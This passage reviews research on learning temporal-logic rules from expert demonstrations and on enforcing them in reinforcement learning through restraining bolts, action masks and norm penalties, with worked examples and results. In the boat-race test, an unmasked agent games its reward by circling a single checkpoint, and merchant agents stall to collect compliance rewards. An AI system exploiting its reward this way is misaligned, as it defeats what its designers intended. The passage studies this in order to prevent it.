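Several recent methods reduce the need for a long list of bad runs. One, described in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), keeps the expert available as a teacher, who only has to label traces and, optionally, answer questions in plain language about what is missing or out of order. The program keeps all the LTLf formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far, constructs a trace on which two of them disagree, and asks the teacher to label it. In tests with a simulated teacher, it identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. It started with ten labelled traces and needed fewer than seven more on average, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to another 16%.

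In the Sapientino example, such a program could soon ask whether "red" alone is good. But the expert in the ICAPS paper cannot interpret fluents, so somebody would have to turn the question into a run the expert can judge, such as an animation of a robot that beeps on red and stops. In *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), a language model answers the membership questions from a description of the task, alongside the expert's demonstrations. This replaces the blanket "yes" with an informed guess, but someone must be able to describe the task in words.

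Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) use only good demonstrations in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*. Their program first builds a tree that contains exactly the demonstrated traces, then generalizes by merging similar states. A handwritten safety formula replaces the bad traces, and the program never merges two states that differ in what the formula still permits. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the learned automaton accepts no unsafe trace, and point out that the formula also excludes the trivial automaton that accepts everything. As with a bolt, the demonstrations may come from a different environment from the one where the robot will work. For Sapientino, though, a formula that ruled out wrong colors would already contain most of the task.

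An expert's choices can also reveal constraints. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) compares what an expert does in the same state after different histories. If a robot on a certain cell heads for red at first but for green once it has visited red, the two histories must lead to different states of the reward machine. A SAT solver then looks for a machine that separates every such pair of histories. Nobody has to label a run as bad, and a single such pair rules out a one-state machine. But unlike the ICAPS method, this method needs both a model of the expert's world and the expert's action probabilities after every history up to a certain length.

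All these methods assume that the recorded traces are accurate. L* with the simulated teacher must fit every trace exactly, so one missed beep can distort the rule. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for up to k wrong true-or-false sensor readings per trace. They require the learned formula to be right about at least one of the traces that differ from the recorded one in at most k readings. To use this method with a bolt, one would have to apply it before deleting the uneventful steps, because a step with a missed beep looks uneventful.

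The 2026 paper by Shehab and colleagues requires the least from the designer, because its method infers the labels as well as the machine. It proves that histories of up to |S| · u² steps contain all the information needed, where |S| is the number of states the expert has and u is an upper limit on the size of the machine. For a 35-cell grid and a five-state machine, that is 875 steps. However, the inferred labels are attached to the expert's states, so a learner with different states could not use them. A bolt meant to be transferred between such agents still needs fluents that its sensors can detect for both.

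## What the transfer experiments showed, and how later bolts enforce rules

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the whole procedure, from watching an expert to training a learner, on three simulated games. In each game, the expert's actions make the task easier than the learner's do.

| Game | Expert | Learner | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | A paddle that fires at the bricks and observes only its own position | A paddle that bounces a ball and also observes the ball's position and velocity | Clear three columns from left to right |
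| Sapientino | A robot that steps up, down, left or right | A robot that drives forward or backward and turns | Beep on red, green and blue, with no bad beep or other color in between |
| Minecraft-like grid | An agent that jumps straight to any resource or tool | An agent that drives and turns | Get iron, get wood and use the factory, with no other operation in between |

They tested each learner by running its finished policy alongside the automaton of the original formula and checking whether that automaton reached an accepting state. The learner had trained only with the automaton that L* built from the expert's traces, so the test could expose a learner that had satisfied an incorrect version of the rule. They report that in all three games the learned automaton was consistent with the task and the learner succeeded.

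They give little evidence beyond that statement. The paper has no learning curves, success rates, repeated runs or comparison with another imitation method. De Giacomo and colleagues omit their results, which they write resemble those of 2019. WhiteMech adds the code and one recording of a learner for each game. In their poster, De Giacomo and colleagues call the learned policies optimal, but no published measurement supports this. A comparison with a learner trained on the handwritten rule would also have shown what is lost by learning through an expert.

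### What the check could detect

The tasks were easy for two reasons. The formula itself had labelled the expert's runs, so no label could be wrong. Each game also had only one good trace, so a program that memorized it and rejected everything else would have recovered the rule exactly, and generalizing could only introduce errors. The cocktail party would have tested generalization because it has many acceptable orders of delivery.

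How much the expert had to demonstrate varied between the games. A column in Breakout can fall only once, so if no two fall together there are 16 possible traces: the empty one, three with one column, six with two and six with all three. An expert could demonstrate all 15 bad ones. In Sapientino the robot can keep beeping, so there are infinitely many bad traces.

A faulty rule could still pass the check in Sapientino, because the learner's own rewards already discourage extra beeps. According to WhiteMech, it loses 0.01 at every step and 1 for each beep on a blank or already visited cell, with or without a bolt. Suppose L* had produced the loose rule "red, later green, later blue", which allows other visits along the way. The robot's best policy would still be to beep on red, green and blue and then stop, because extra beeps would lose reward by taking more steps. The original automaton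 would accept that sequence. Exposing the fault would require a learner that is rewarded for deviating, such as a robot that earns points on yellow cells. Breakout comes closest, because the paddle earns a reward for every brick in any order.

The two descriptions of Sapientino also conflict. De Giacomo and colleagues write that neither robot can see its position on the grid, while WhiteMech lists the coordinates in the state of both. WhiteMech's description is almost certainly right. Without the coordinates, the learner would observe only its heading and the automaton's state. Neither changes while it drives in a straight line, so once it chose to drive forward, it would never stop to beep.

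De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs some relationship between the two agents' actions, though it can be "quite loose" and nobody has to write it down. The learner should be able to cause the same events as the expert, and should not be able to do harm that the expert could not. Suppose the expert is a hovering robot that never knocks over a vase, and the learner drives on wheels. The expert's runs then contain no bad trace with a broken vase, even if the bolt could sense one. Because the simulated teacher accepts any trace that is not on the bad list, it would accept one in which the learner breaks a vase.

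### A goal or a constraint

The rule in each game combines a goal, such as visiting red, green and blue, with a prohibition on doing anything else in between. The bolt enforces both only through its reward, so a learner that breaks the rule loses at most the reward it could still have earned. If a wall blocked the blue cell, the robot could not earn that reward, and the bolt would give it no reason to avoid yellow. The learner therefore receives something better described as a goal with conditions attached than as a constraint.

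In a November 2023 talk on the work of Varricchione and colleagues, Natasha Alechina separated these two uses of logic. A specification of what an agent should achieve can generate rewards. She described a shield or restraining bolt, used for what the agent should not do, as an automaton "intercepting unsafe actions". The original bolt does not intercept actions, but a version she had developed with De Giacomo and others does.

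### Preemptive restraining bolts

A preemptive restraining bolt removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices before it acts. Varricchione and colleagues introduced it at a 2023 workshop and renamed it pure-past action masking in their fuller 2024 paper. The designer writes one formula for each action, in a temporal logic that refers only to the past, and the action is available exactly when its formula is true of the history so far. For the robot waiter, only the action "serve" needs a restriction:

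```
"Serve" is available if the robot is at a guest's cell and either

  it holds a snack, and this guest has not had a snack before

or

  it holds a drink, and this guest has not had a drink before,
  and the guest is an adult or the drink has no alcohol
```

If the robot is holding a beer in front of a child, it cannot choose "serve" and has to get something else.

At each step, the mask reads its fluents, determines which formulas are true and passes the permitted actions to the agent. The agent chooses one and receives only its own reward, since this kind of bolt adds none. However long the run, the mask needs to store only one bit for each part of a formula, rather than the whole history, because the logic's two basic temporal operators, "yesterday" and "since", can be updated from one step to the next. For example, "A since B" is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A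 since B" was true a step ago. The number of states the agent has to learn about grows at most exponentially with the size of the formulas, whereas the automaton in an ordinary bolt can grow doubly exponentially.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy that obeys the mask. The agent obeys during training as well as afterwards because it never has a forbidden action to choose. The proof assumes that at least one action is always available. In practice, the guarantee also depends on accurate sensors and on formulas that capture what the designer wants.

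#### What the designer has to know

Varricchione and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot water tank that must never empty or fill completely. The valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second can flow out at any time. Someone has to work out the mask's limits from these flow rates. The mask permits "open" only up to 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, bringing the level to 99. It permits "close" only at 4 litres or more, because the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

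The printed formulas mistakenly apply the limits to every command, including one that leaves the valve as it is. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and a second later the level is 95. It cannot choose "open", because the level is above 93, and it cannot choose "close", because the valve has been open for only one second. If these are its only two actions, as the description implies, it has none left, which the proof assumes cannot happen. The mask needs separate conditions for changing the valve and for leaving it as it is.

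Shields, an earlier method, compute such limits automatically. The designer supplies a rule about the whole system and a simplified model of how the world behaves, and a program finds every action that could eventually lead to a violation. The computation takes time doubly exponential in the length of the rule, and the model may be hard to obtain. Varricchione and colleagues prove that every shield has a mask with the same effect, provided the mask can use the same information. They recommend masks where the safety rule translates easily into conditions on single actions.

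#### Test results

They compared the mask with an ordinary bolt at a cocktail party with four guests on a 5×5 grid, using the learning settings from 2019. Over ten runs of 4,000 episodes each, the masked robot learned to complete its deliveries sooner. The robot with the ordinary bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times. If that is the total for one run, it broke them about once every 24 episodes.

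Varricchione and colleagues attribute the faster learning to having fewer actions to choose from. The two robots also received different rewards and information, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

Their other test is a boat race around a small track. The boat loses 1 point per step and gains 3 whenever it reaches one of four checkpoints in the clockwise direction. It can earn points without progressing around the track by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint. An unmasked Q-learning agent did this and scored 0 on the intended measure, clockwise moves minus counterclockwise ones. The masked agent learned to complete laps correctly, but the designer had already supplied much of the solution in the mask's four rules. One rule allows a move west only if the last checkpoint was south or east, and the others set matching conditions for the other three directions.

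#### Masks on different agents

A mask can transfer only between agents that share the actions it restricts. In Sapientino, both robots have a "beep" action, so one formula could prevent either of them from beeping on the wrong color. The same is true of "get" and "use" in the Minecraft game. With either mask, the agent would still need a reward to make it finish the task.

In Breakout, a mask could remove "fire" from the firing paddle's actions whenever a shot would finish a column too early. The paddle with the ball can only move left, move right or stay, and whether one of these moves will finish column 2 too early depends on where the ball goes next. A mask for this paddle would need a model of the ball's flight, whereas an ordinary bolt works unchanged on both paddles. Varricchione and colleagues do not test a mask on two kinds of agent or derive one from an expert's behaviour.

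### Bolts for social and legal norms

A group at TU Wien in Vienna kept the idea of steering agents through rewards but reversed it. They wanted agents to follow norms, which are rules an agent ought to follow but can break. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding an agent for compliance can make it stall. A rule such as "never cut wood" holds from the start until the agent breaks it, so a bolt that gives a reward of r at every step where the rule holds rewards the agent for doing nothing.

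In their example, a merchant collects goods, earning 50 points for each item and another 100 for selling it at a market. They calculate that with γ = 0.9 no value of r works, because r must be above 103 to make the merchant leave the wood alone but below 60 to make it go to market instead of lingering until the episode ends.

The figure of 103 assumes that cutting wood forfeits a single reward. Under the bolt's definition, the rule stays false from then on, so the merchant forfeits all later rewards too, and any r above 22.0 is enough. But the merchant could instead linger for a while and then go to market. Waiting is better whenever r is more than a tenth of the value of setting off at once, which is true for any r above 21.6, so the conclusion still holds, but by a small margin.

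This problem doesn't arise in the transfer experiments because the bolt gives its reward at the third event, which ends the episode. For rules that hold from the start, the Done fluent would likewise limit the bolt to giving its reward once.

Neufeld and colleagues solve the problem by penalizing violations instead. When the automaton for a norm detects a violation, the agent receives a penalty and the automaton resets, so the next violation brings another penalty. Separate penalties can also express what the agent should do after breaking a norm. In one test, the merchant receives a penalty of 5 for entering bandit territory and 120 for refusing to hand over its goods when attacked there. When the map forces it through one dangerous area, it hands over the goods, then avoids a second area where it could have collected more resources.

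In a 2025 paper by Neufeld and colleagues, the designer ranks the norms and the penalties are computed from that ranking. They prove that an optimal policy then minimizes the discounted number of violations of the highest norm and, among the policies that achieve this, does the same for the next norm down. The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, so violations can still occur during training. The computation is also demanding, taking about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for two norms on a small grid.

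A strict ranking of norms can have absurd results when every useful action carries some risk. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car that would never leave the garage because its highest norm is to avoid collisions. They instead search for penalties by trial, using a score that allows slightly more violations of a high norm in return for far fewer of a lower one.

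They tested the method with neural networks in the game Pac-Man, using two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. The "hungry" norm, which takes priority when both apply, requires Pac-Man to eat one before its score reaches 100. Each result is an average over 20 separately trained policies, with 10,000 games per policy.

| Norms in force | Measure | No bolt: DQN / PPO | Bolt: DQN | Bolt: PPO |
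|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Ghosts eaten per game | 3.71 / 3.64 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Hungry | Games with a violation | 65% / 73% | 12% | 6% |
| Both | Games that violate "hungry" | 65% / 73% | 41% | 4% |
| Both | Ghosts eaten per game | 3.71 / 3.64 | 0.09 | 1.03 |

With both norms in force, PPO comes close to the ideal of eating exactly one ghost per game. DQN mostly avoids ghosts, but it violates the more important norm in two games out of five and wins only 18% of its games. Even where enforcement works, it lowers the score. With the vegan norm, PPO's average falls from 1,498 to 839. These results are far better documented than the 2020 transfer experiments, and they show that penalties can make violations rare without ruling them out.

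The Pac-Man experiments also apply the same norms to agents that received 83 features of the game and to agents that learned from images. With DQN, the image-based agents ate even fewer ghosts under the vegan norm, 0.0009 per game, but training failed when "vegan" and "hungry" conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay between passing up a ghost and the penalty for it. All the agents had the same actions, and each learned from scratch under hand-written norms. None of the three papers on norms derives a rule from an expert's behaviour or transfers one to an agent with different actions. Such a transfer would be harder with the 2024 and 2025 versions, because their norms can refer directly to actions, such as "extract" or "unload", that another agent may not have.
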